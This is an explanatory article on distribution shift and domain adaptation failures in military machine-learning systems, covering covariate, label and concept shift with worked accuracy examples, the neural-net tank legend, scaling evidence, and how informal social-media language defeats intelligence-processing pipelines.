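# Domain adaptation and transfer learning failures in military AI systems

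## What it means for a model to meet a new domain

Developers train a machine-learning model by feeding it a large body of examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples well. The model can then handle new inputs, provided they resemble the examples. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in drone video, transcribe and translate intercepted speech, sort through text, and help decide whom or what to strike. Many of these models were trained on different kinds of data, such as civilian photographs, clean recordings, edited prose, simulations, or data from an earlier war. When the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, its accuracy can fall sharply, often with no sign of this in the output. Researchers call the difference distribution shift and study remedies for it under the names transfer learning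 and domain adaptation.

### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Its developers collect inputs, and people give each one a label, which is the correct answer, such as "tank" or "truck" for an image. The developers train the model on most of the collection (the training data) and hold back the rest (the test data). They then count how often the model classifies the test data correctly. The accuracy percentages in papers and sales brochures usually come from this kind of test.

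A model could score perfectly on its training data by memorising the answers, so developers hold back some examples to test whether it has learned anything more general. But these examples come from the same collection as the training data, with the same cameras, season and labellers. Anyone who treats the test score as a forecast is assuming that training data, test data and all future data are independent draws from a single probability distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and observe that developers often make it for systems that will work in an open world.

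The probability of meeting input x in the test data is p(x), and the probability that the model answers x correctly is a(x). Accuracy on the test distribution is then the sum of p(x)·a(x) over all inputs, which the test score estimates. Once the model is in use, inputs arrive with different probabilities, q(x), and accuracy becomes the sum of q(x)·a(x). If q is concentrated on inputs that almost never occur under p, accuracy on the test distribution puts almost no limit on accuracy in use.

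Here is an invented case. A classifier picks out social-media posts that report troop movements. It is right on 95% of posts in formal language and on 60% of informal ones. Its developers test it on 2,000 posts, of which 1,900 are formal. It gets 95 of the formal posts wrong and 40 of the informal ones, which makes 135 errors and a score of

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%.

An intelligence unit then runs the classifier on a stream in which 80% of the posts are informal. Accuracy is now

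0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67%.

The unit now gets 660 wrong answers per 2,000 posts instead of 135. The model and its accuracy on each type of post have not changed. Errors rose because more of the posts are now informal, which the model gets wrong more often.

A larger test set from the same place would not have helped. Chance moves the score by about one percentage point either way with 2,000 posts and by about a tenth of a point with 200,000, but in both cases the estimate approaches 93.25%, which is the wrong figure for this stream. Separate scores for formal and informal posts would have helped, because the unit could then have worked out the 67% in advance. But someone would have had to think of splitting the posts by formality, and the test set would have needed enough informal posts to score. With only 100 of them, the 60% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. If all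 2,000 test posts had been formal, the developers would have reported 95% and not known about the weakness.

Gaps of this size occur in real models. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, cites two civilian cases. Qiu and Yuille found in 2016 that a widely used object detector's average precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the camera angle. Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. Awasthi and colleagues found in 2021 that leading speech recognisers had a word error rate of 4% for American English and 11% to 55% for Indian-accented English. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Newer models have replaced both systems, but a single average can still hide a spread this wide.

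Piratla also warns that such failures go unnoticed. An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. It assigns every input to some class, so each of the intelligence unit's 660 wrong answers looks just like a right one. In *Known Unknowns*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) concludes that commanders cannot always expect an autonomous system to perform in use as it did in testing, because conflict is harsh, fast-changing and full of people trying to deceive the sensors.

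### Source domain, target domain and what passes between them

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010), which gave the field a common set of definitions. The survey defines a domain as a feature space, the set of all possible inputs in a given format, together with a probability distribution P(X) over that space, which specifies how often each input occurs. Two collections of documents belong to different domains if they are in different languages, because the feature space differs, or if they are in the same language but on different topics, because the distribution differs. A task consists of the set of possible labels and the rule P(Y|X) that links inputs to labels.

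The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. "Target" here does not mean a military target.

Pan and Yang define transfer learning as using knowledge from a source domain and source task to improve learning of a target task in a target domain, where the domains, the tasks, or both differ. Domain adaptation is the narrower case in which the task stays the same and the domain changes. Retraining an everyday-object classifier to distinguish types of armoured vehicle is transfer learning, because the labels are new. Altering a vehicle detector that works over desert so that it works over snow is domain adaptation, because the pictures change but the labels stay the same. Pan and Yang place domain adaptation in a setting with plenty of labelled source data and no labelled target data. Usage has since loosened, and Piratla also counts methods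 that use labelled target data as domain adaptation.

Both appeal to engineers because they reuse what a model has already learned, whereas collecting and labelling new data for every setting is expensive and sometimes impossible. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for systems that could apply skills from earlier tasks to new ones. But if the source and target are too different, reuse can make a model worse at its new task than it would have been without the old knowledge. In their survey, Pan and Yang call this negative transfer and list ways of avoiding it among the field's then open problems.

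In practice, people use "domain" less strictly than the definition suggests. Piratla describes a domain as a coherent body of inputs that share hidden factors, such as newswire articles, tweets or product reviews, and adds that the boundaries depend on the application. Chest X-rays might be divided by age group, hospital or make of scanner. Drone images might be divided by altitude, season or lens, and intercepted speech by dialect or radio set, but nobody can list all the possible divisions in advance.

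Safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which developers claim a system is safe. Training data rarely cover all of it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its domain, so the developers make no safety claim about them. But the reader may also fail on a rare European sign that is inside the domain and appears in only a few training images. A specification that covers "all weather" is therefore no evidence that the training data did.

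### Three ways in which data can change

Let x stand for an input and y for its correct label. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how common each class is, p(y|x) which label is right for a given input, and p(x|y) what the members of a class look like. The full distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y).

Each of the three standard shifts changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

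In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), does not. For example, a detector trained on daytime images of a road might be flown over the same road at night. A tank is still a tank in the dark, but few of the training images looked like the new ones. Hodge and colleagues list the usual causes: a blurred or vibrating camera, more rain or fog than the designers expected, an unrepresentative sample, and use of the system somewhere it was not designed for. A military campaign can produce all of these in a week. The model fails even though the true rule is unchanged, because it learned only an approximation of that rule from different inputs.

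In label shift, also called prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Suppose a detector flags 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of trucks. When its developers test it on 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. It is then used on a supply road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank and the rest are trucks. Tanks and trucks look the same as they did in the test, but 10,000 vehicles now produce 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms are correct. Overall accuracy still rises from 92.5% to about 95%, even though most alarms are false, because the detector classifies trucks more accurately than tanks and trucks are now a larger share of the vehicles.

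In concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. For example, a classifier might mark vehicles as hostile or friendly by their type. If an ally captures several dozen tanks of a type that only the enemy had used, and puts them into service, the images look the same as before but "hostile" is no longer always the right label. A change in the legal definition of a combatant would have a similar effect on a system that classifies people. Monitoring the inputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because their distribution has not changed. Somebody has to notice the change and supply new labels.

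These categories are harder to separate in practice. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle, because p(x) changes in both cases. When tanks become rare, for example, pictures of tanks become rare too. The two shifts differ in what stays fixed, and the choice of repair depends on that. On the supply road, the detector flags 5.85% of all vehicles. The old error rates still hold there, so an analyst can subtract the 5% false-alarm rate, divide by the 85-point gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, and recover the true share of tanks, 1%. At night the old error rates no longer hold, and the same calculation gives a wrong answer that looks just as precise. Real deployments can combine all three shifts. When a force moves from a training ground at home to a foreign city in winter, the images and the proportions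 of each class change, and quite possibly the correct labels for the same images do too.

### The military systems concerned

Distribution shift matters for many kinds of military software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey these kinds and argue that criticism of one often does not apply to another. They concede that secrecy forced them to extrapolate in places. Much of what outsiders know about particular products comes from the vendors' marketing or from journalists.

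Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military objects in images, radar or other sensor data. It is used to help intelligence analysts and to guide weapons. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with a recognition algorithm reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough. Variety probably matters more than the number of frames, since 800,000 frames from one test range in one season would still be a single domain.

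Other systems work on language. Primer markets a tool that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, filters out music and interference, translates the speech into English and summarises it. Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained system could flag local expressions as suspect when they are harmless to the people who use them. Palantir's MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors and social-media posts, and uses language models to search text for hostile actors, their locations and their intentions.

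Decision-support systems turn such material into recommendations. Israel's Lavender, known mainly through reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, gives individuals a risk score and ranks them for possible attack. The score is based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. That last feature shows how domain shift could affect a system that uses no camera. Moving house often may single a person out in peacetime, but it means little in a war that displaces whole neighbourhoods. UNIDIR also counts cybersecurity among the military uses of AI. Network-defence software often learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it depends on ordinary traffic staying much the same.

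### Why the training data come from somewhere else

One reason is secrecy. Armed forces restrict access to operational imagery, and for a long time the restriction applied to models as well. In March 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report by *MIT Technology Review* that commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks could read classified data but not learn from it. Summarising a secret document does not change a model's internal numbers, so its behaviour still comes from public text. The Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions on classified material, after a first trial with unclassified data.

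Military images are also scarce, because war is rare and the equipment that matters most is seldom photographed. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected 959 images of fifteen types of military vehicle from the web. After they set aside images for validation and testing, 24 per type remained for training. By comparison, COCO, a standard civilian collection of photographs of everyday things such as cars, apples and suitcases, has 328,000 images. This imbalance led Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, to try civilian models on military images, though they concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

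So developers start from civilian models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems on sale, on both classified and unclassified networks. These models were trained on far more data than any army could collect, which narrows many gaps, but little of that data is military. Fokkinga and colleagues note that a large image generator can draw a convincing four-wheeled armed reconnaissance vehicle but lack the knowledge to depict a specific type and its fittings correctly.

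Ukraine is the main exception to the shortage. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds about 5 million battlefield images and video frames from cameras and infrared sensors, and new combat data keep arriving. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that Britain gained access in August 2026. A month later, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that up to twelve British firms may train models on the platform, provided the data never leave Ukraine's protected system.

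These data come from real combat, but from only one war, with its own vehicles, terrain and style of fighting. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that systems trained on them help identify about 70% of enemy military targets in real time. That figure applies to the Ukrainian front, and a buyer who plans to fight elsewhere cannot assume the same result. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from the British partnership is expected to go to a defence site in Britain, to protect bases from protesters and from people gathering intelligence. Any part of it trained on tanks and infantry in Ukraine will receive very different inputs there.

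## Why accuracy falls when the data change

### Gaps in the training data

Training fixes a model's behaviour only near its examples. Suppose an engineer records three measurements: an input of 0 gives 0, an input of 1 gives 1 and an input of 2 gives 2. The rule y = x fits them perfectly. So does

y = x + k · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number k, because the added part is zero at all three inputs. At an input of 5, the simple rule gives 5, while the longer one gives 65 if k is 1 and −55 if k is −1. Nothing in the measurements favours one answer over the others, and a test on more inputs of 0, 1 and 2 would give every version a perfect score.

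A large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and many settings of them fit the same training data about equally well. Training ends up at one of these settings. If all the training images show vehicles from the ground, the network will still produce an answer for a vehicle seen from above, but it was not trained on any examples of that view. The answer may be right, since networks often carry over some of what they have learned. Piratla calls a model's behaviour on such unseen inputs unknown.

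More data will not always fix a gap in what a model has learned. Hodge and colleagues point out that their traffic-sign reader may miss a sign even without a shortage of examples, because the developers chose the training settings with the highest overall score and the reader did not learn that sign under those settings. Missing one sign barely lowers the average, so the developers may not notice.

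### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because it learned the wrong thing from plentiful data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of tanks and 1,000 of trucks and, by chance, 950 of the tanks were photographed on sand and 950 of the trucks on tarmac. A rule that calls everything on sand a tank is right 95% of the time without using any feature of the vehicle. It also scores about 95% on held-out photographs, because they come from the same collection. In a town where every vehicle drives on tarmac, the same rule would miss every tank.

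The sand is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting link to it. The surface behind a vehicle can be a shortcut in radar images as well as photographs. Shortcuts are one reason models fail under covariate shift. Piratla divides the input into features with a stable link to the label and features that go with the label only in certain domains. A model that uses both kinds loses accuracy when the domain changes.

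Training can produce a classifier that relies on a shortcut instead of the tank's shape, which works everywhere, even when the problem is easy and the model is carefully chosen. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this in simple linear classifiers, on tasks where one would expect them to succeed. The paper traces the failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical, and then looks for both in neural networks trained on modified image collections.

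The most famous example of a shortcut is a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks hidden among trees. In the usual telling, the network classified the held-out photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance on a new set. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. Piratla retells this as an anecdote, as do many textbooks and lectures.

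Nobody has traced an original experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the tank story, found that they differ on almost everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, they appear in sunshine or under cloud, and the mistake is discovered within hours or during a demonstration for officers. The earliest printed version in the essay is from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story and called it a legend. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search, considered a real image collection as a possible source but ruled it out because of that 1992 version.

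The story may have grown out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in pictures, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone checked. The essay also describes a real project from those years, Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall's work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

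According to the essay, bias in training collections is real but the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images at random, which makes the story's mistake of relying on brightness unlikely. Some of the documented cases it cites are serious but far from total failures. Torralba and Efros reported in 2011 that a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one standard photograph collection to another. Other cases are closer to the legend. A 2019 study found that an older type of classifier was recognising horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs.

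### Changed proportions

Even a model with no gaps and no shortcuts can mislead its users when the mix of classes changes. The supply-road detector described earlier, which flags 90% of tanks and 5% of trucks, did so. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. If s is the share of tanks among all vehicles, the share of alarms that are right is

0.90 · s / (0.90 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s)).

An alarm is 18 times as likely for a tank as for a truck (90% divided by 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a tank by 18. In the developers' test, the odds start even and rise to 18 to 1, so 95% of alarms are right. If one vehicle in ten is a tank, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 1, so 67% of alarms are right. On the supply road, where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, so 15% of alarms are right. For 90% of alarms to be right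 on that road, the detector would have to keep its hit rate and cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

If the new proportions are known, an engineer can correct a model's stated confidence without retraining it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in use ÷ odds of the class in training).

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks gives 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, that a vehicle is a tank. On the supply road, where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/99, which lowers the confidence to 50%. The correction can also raise confidence. A model trained on data in which one vehicle in a hundred was a tank might give a 10% chance that an unclear image shows a tank. At a front where half the vehicles are tanks, the corrected figure is 92%, and an operator who relied on the original 10% would probably ignore a tank.

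The correction assumes that the original confidence figures were accurate and that tanks and trucks still look as they did in training. It also adds no evidence, so a commander on the supply road learns that most alarms are false but not which ones. Raising the alarm threshold removes many of the false alarms but also makes the system miss more tanks.

### Changed meanings

When the right answer for an input changes, old data become misleading. In the earlier example of the captured tanks, suppose that 1,000 training images of the type are labeled "hostile" and that the ally now operates 30% of such tanks in the area. Engineers often handle a change in inputs with importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. That would not help here, because all 1,000 images are labeled "hostile" regardless of their weight. The model would still call every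 such tank hostile and be wrong about 30% of them.

Reweighting can make the old p(x) match the new one, but p(y|x) still comes from the old labels. If the two sides' tanks look identical, the model needs both new labels and another input that distinguishes them, such as a marking or a radio signal.

The same thing happens in civilian systems. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, give the example of a stock-market model whose learned relationships stop holding after a sudden and perhaps permanent change in the market. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new laws among the possible shifts for language models. A new law can make a previously correct answer to a legal question wrong, even when the question is the same.

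### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain can be expected to work in another. Their answer, for problems with two classes, is a bound:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + joint error.

The source error is how often the trained classifier is wrong in the domain that supplied its training data. An ordinary test measures it.

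The divergence measures how much the source and target domains differ, counting only differences that can be detected by at least one classifier in the family from which training selects. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on a certain fraction of source inputs and a certain fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. It requires no labels, because it compares classifiers with each other and not with the correct answers.

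The joint error is the source error plus the target error of the ideal classifier, which is the classifier in the family with the lowest such sum. If the joint error is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains.

When the trained classifier is wrong about a target input, either the ideal classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most the ideal classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. On source inputs, the two disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

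If the source error is 4%, half the divergence is 15 points and the joint error is 6%, the target error is at most 25%, but it could also be 3%. The bound is often too high to be useful as a number. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. When they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing. The ordering of the distances was still informative, because sources further from the clothing reviews gave higher errors.

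The estimate also cannot provide a guarantee, because it is at or below the true divergence, and a valid upper bound needs a figure at or above it. The researchers obtained the estimate by training a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. It ranges from its minimum, when the classifier cannot tell them apart, to its maximum, when the classifier separates them perfectly. Computing a figure that would give a valid upper bound was intractable for their classifiers.

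The joint error cannot be measured without labels from the target domain, because one of its two terms is the error rate there. Unlabelled images cannot replace those labels, as the captured tanks show. Suppose the tanks make up 20% of the vehicles in view and all of them have changed hands. The new images look exactly like the old ones, so the divergence is zero, and the source error may be zero too. But any classifier must be wrong about those tanks either before or after the capture, so the joint error is at least 20%. If no tank had changed hands, the unlabelled images would have been identical, but the joint error could have been zero.

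Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure the joint error would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed that the joint error was small for product reviews, because a classifier that knows the words of praise and complaint should work for any product. An armed force that relies on unlabelled data from a new theatre has to make a similar assumption, with less reason to trust it.

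### Whether more data solve the problem

Many engineers expect, with good reason, that very large and varied training sets will remove most of these difficulties. If the training data include deserts, cities, snow and night, few conditions are left without examples. The model also finds it harder to rely on shortcuts. Sand may be enough to identify the tanks in one photographer's collection, but it is of little use across millions of pictures from different people, places and cameras. The essay on the tank legend makes the same point.

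Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *LAION-C*. They invented six distortions that ordinary web images are very unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 vision models on them. In a laboratory, 19 people sorted the same kinds of pictures. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at such tasks. Now the best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three, although people still did better on the hardest version of one distortion.

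Li and colleagues also explain that older robustness tests have lost their value because they added blur, noise or compression to clean photographs, and web-scale training sets are full of pictures with those distortions. A high score may therefore mean only that the model was trained on similar pictures. On the new distortions, results varied widely between models. One large model was right on 99.8% of clean pictures but only 24.6% of those with stickers, although the best model easily beat the best person on that distortion.

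Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the effect of variety in training data separately from the effect of its amount. They used CLIP, a widely used model that learns from captioned images and had a reputation for handling both drawings and photographs. When they trained it only on 57 million natural photographs filtered from a web collection, it correctly classified 39.7% of photographs but only 17.8% of drawings, paintings and similar pictures. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with such pictures, keeping the total the same, accuracy on those pictures rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

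More photographs did not close the gap. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs stayed, on most of the drawing tests, at roughly 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large mixed collections. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. That is encouraging for armies, which can get civilian images by the million and military ones by the hundred. But they still need the military images, and while the web has plenty of drawings, it has very few infrared images of a new armoured vehicle.

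Similar results appear in models trained on tables of records, the kind of data used by systems that score people on phone and movement data. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight civilian tasks, including fraud detection and flight delays, with 10,000 to about ten million examples. More training data usually improved results both on familiar data and on data that was later or otherwise different. On several tasks, however, beyond around a million examples, accuracy fell on the shifted data while it kept rising on familiar data.

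The reversal depended on how the researchers chose the final model. Developers normally train many versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a separate portion of held-back data. When that set resembled the training data, the chosen version often fitted the training data too closely. When it came from the shifted conditions, the neural networks that the researchers trained from scratch generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. A modest labelled sample from the new domain may therefore be more useful for choosing a model than another million old records. Tabular foundation models, which come already trained and take the new task's examples as part of their input, did better when some shifted examples were included, but on some tasks they still got worse as the amount of old data increased. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular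 Foundation Models* (2026) compared nine such models on three datasets. Those trained on real tables were more accurate than those trained on artificial ones, but they lost about as much accuracy when the data shifted.

Making the model itself larger helps even less reliably. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested ordinary image classifiers of increasing size. The larger ones did no better on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds or on tumour slides from other hospitals, and only one early increase in size helped on satellite images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Adding text to the picture changed 25% of the smallest model's answers and 39% to 49% of the larger models' answers, although the larger models were generally more accurate on unaltered pictures. Some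 of the changes corrected wrong answers, so the figures measure instability, not just lost accuracy.

These general models also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a test from GPT-4o errors that came from 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Because the questions were drawn from one model's errors, that figure is weak evidence of how often shortcuts cause trouble in everyday use, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some shortcuts raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the gain apparently extended to kinds that the model had not been trained on. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still described reliance on backgrounds as common, and worked with models of seven to nine billion parameters.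 These are small compared with the leading commercial systems, but a drone or missile that must work without a data link can carry only a small model. Progress in the largest models therefore does not show that the problem is solved for weapons.

In robustness tests, models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, but this pattern can reverse within a large part of the unfamiliar data. A buyer therefore cannot always rely on choosing the model that scores best on familiar data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Across all the test images, accuracy on the familiar systems and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. Within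 a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so the models that did best on the familiar systems tended to do worst on that subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues used a search procedure designed to find such subsets, so a random sample would probably look different. They also checked the result on models not used in the search, and found that picking the hardest images did not reproduce it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many popular tests, the shortcuts do not change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. If so, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a model does not use shortcuts.

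Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. In tests on handwritten digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when many training labels were wrong and the models fitted them, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Stopping training before the models fitted the wrong labels prevented this. Battlefield analysts work fast and often cannot confirm what they saw, so their labels are likely to contain many such errors, and collecting more labels in the same way would not make them more accurate.

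## From formal text to social-media language

Intelligence units read public posts because people near a front often describe what they see before any official source does. Analysts cannot read them all, so software filters, translates and summarises them first. O'Donnell (2025) reported in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that Marines on ships in the Pacific tried generative AI for this kind of work during 2024. According to the news site Inside Telecom, the tool came from Vannevar Labs, a company founded by former CIA staff, and draws on open sources from more than 180 countries in 80 languages. Haver (2025) concluded in *Artificial Eyes* that China's military had designed similar systems and had probably bought some.

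The Marine officers praised the time they saved, which does not measure accuracy. The accuracy figures below come mainly from civilian text such as drug slang, film gossip and restaurant reviews. Applying them to reports of troop movements is an inference, although soldiers and civilians near a front post on the same platforms and use similar nonstandard spellings.

Here is an invented post from eastern Ukraine, mostly in Russian: "shchas 12 korobochek cherez shchastya na most, krasota )))". This literally means "now 12 little boxes through happiness to the bridge, lovely )))". A local reader would understand that twelve armoured vehicles are driving through the town of Shchastia towards the bridge, and that the writer is unhappy about it. "Little box" is Russian military slang for an armoured vehicle, the town's name is the Ukrainian word for "happiness", and Russian speakers use closing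 brackets as a smiley.

### From spelling to meaning

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model represents each token by numbers that reflect how the token was used in training. Common words usually stay whole, while rare strings are split into pieces. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) give the example of "coffee", which is one token, and "cofee", which becomes "co", "fe" and "e". The model can apply what it learned about "coffee" to "cofee" only if it has also learned that these three fragments, which appear in many unrelated words, mean coffee when they come in this order.

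In the convoy post, "shchas" is a colloquial spelling of "seychas", the Russian for "now". A tokeniser trained on newspaper text may split the word into pieces, and the system may then miss the time of the sighting. Such spellings are common. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites one study in which about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling, and another in which a 10% typo rate lowered the performance of large language models.

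Newer models handle unusual token splits better than the coffee example suggests. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) split ordinary text into tokens randomly, in ways the models had not seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Stronger models generally kept more. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks, so a good result in English is weak evidence of robustness in Ukrainian.

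Slang causes a different problem, because a word's meaning can change while its spelling stays the same. "Korobochka" is an ordinary Russian word, and a model that learned it from edited text will associate it with cartons and gifts. Its correct reading is different among soldiers, which is a small case of concept shift.

Posts also leave out what their readers already know. A writer may mention "the bridge" without naming it because the thread makes clear which bridge is meant. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CULTURE-CMT*, give a Chinese example in which a commenter complains that "Ziwei" has lost all fighting spirit. Ziwei is a character in a well-known television drama, but the comment appeared under a post about a tennis tournament in Rome, and tennis fans use the name for the player Alexander Zverev. Missing capitals and punctuation remove further clues. A reader might recognize "Shchastya"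 as a town when it is capitalized, but in lower case it looks like the Ukrainian word for happiness.

The town's name is also in Ukrainian, while the rest of the post is in Russian. A model built only for Russian could mistake it for a misspelling of "schastye", Russian for "happiness". Researchers treat such mixtures as a separate problem. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026), for example, cites a paper on judging sentiment in mixed-language Ukrainian posts. Arabic posts similarly mix dialect with the standard language.

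Irony reverses the meaning of words that a model otherwise classifies correctly. In an ironic post, "lovely" and a smiley still count as signs of a happy writer, and only someone who knows what the post refers to can tell that the writer means the opposite. Vocabulary also changes over time, even when no enemy is deliberately changing code words, so a model that handles this year's slang may miss next year's.

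### Errors along a pipeline

Suppose an intelligence unit runs the convoy post through three programs. An entity recogniser marks places, people and equipment, a translator puts the post into English, and a classifier raises an alert if the result describes a military movement.

The recogniser probably finds no place, because "shchastya" is in lower case, and no equipment, because the vehicles are called "boxes". Similar mistakes occur in practice. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025), a study of tweets about the war in Ukraine, reports that its recogniser mislabelled the city of Bakhmut. The study also left "Volodymyr Zelensky" and "Volodymyr Zelenskyi" as separate names. In an alerting system, two spellings of a village's name would likewise split reports about it between two entries. In examples from *Data Annealing for Informal Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), even models trained on tweets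 missed the lower-case name "john wertheim" and took "SFW" ("safe for work") for a place.

The translator then outputs something like "Now 12 boxes through happiness to the bridge, beautiful :)". Nothing in the clean English shows that two of the words were guesses. Some projects translate text before extracting entities from it. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine, translated all its articles into English and then ran an English entity recogniser on them. That order is reasonable for edited news, but with the convoy post, the recogniser would receive the word "happiness" and could not recover the town.

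The alert classifier now has a cheerful sentence about boxes that mentions no vehicles or place, so it raises no alert. Adding "korobochka" to a list of alarm words would catch this post, but also posts from people waiting for parcels. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) show how common such false matches can be in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. Of 5,895 tweets that contained "smack", a slang word for heroin, 28 were about opioids, so an alarm on the word alone would be right about once in 200 times.

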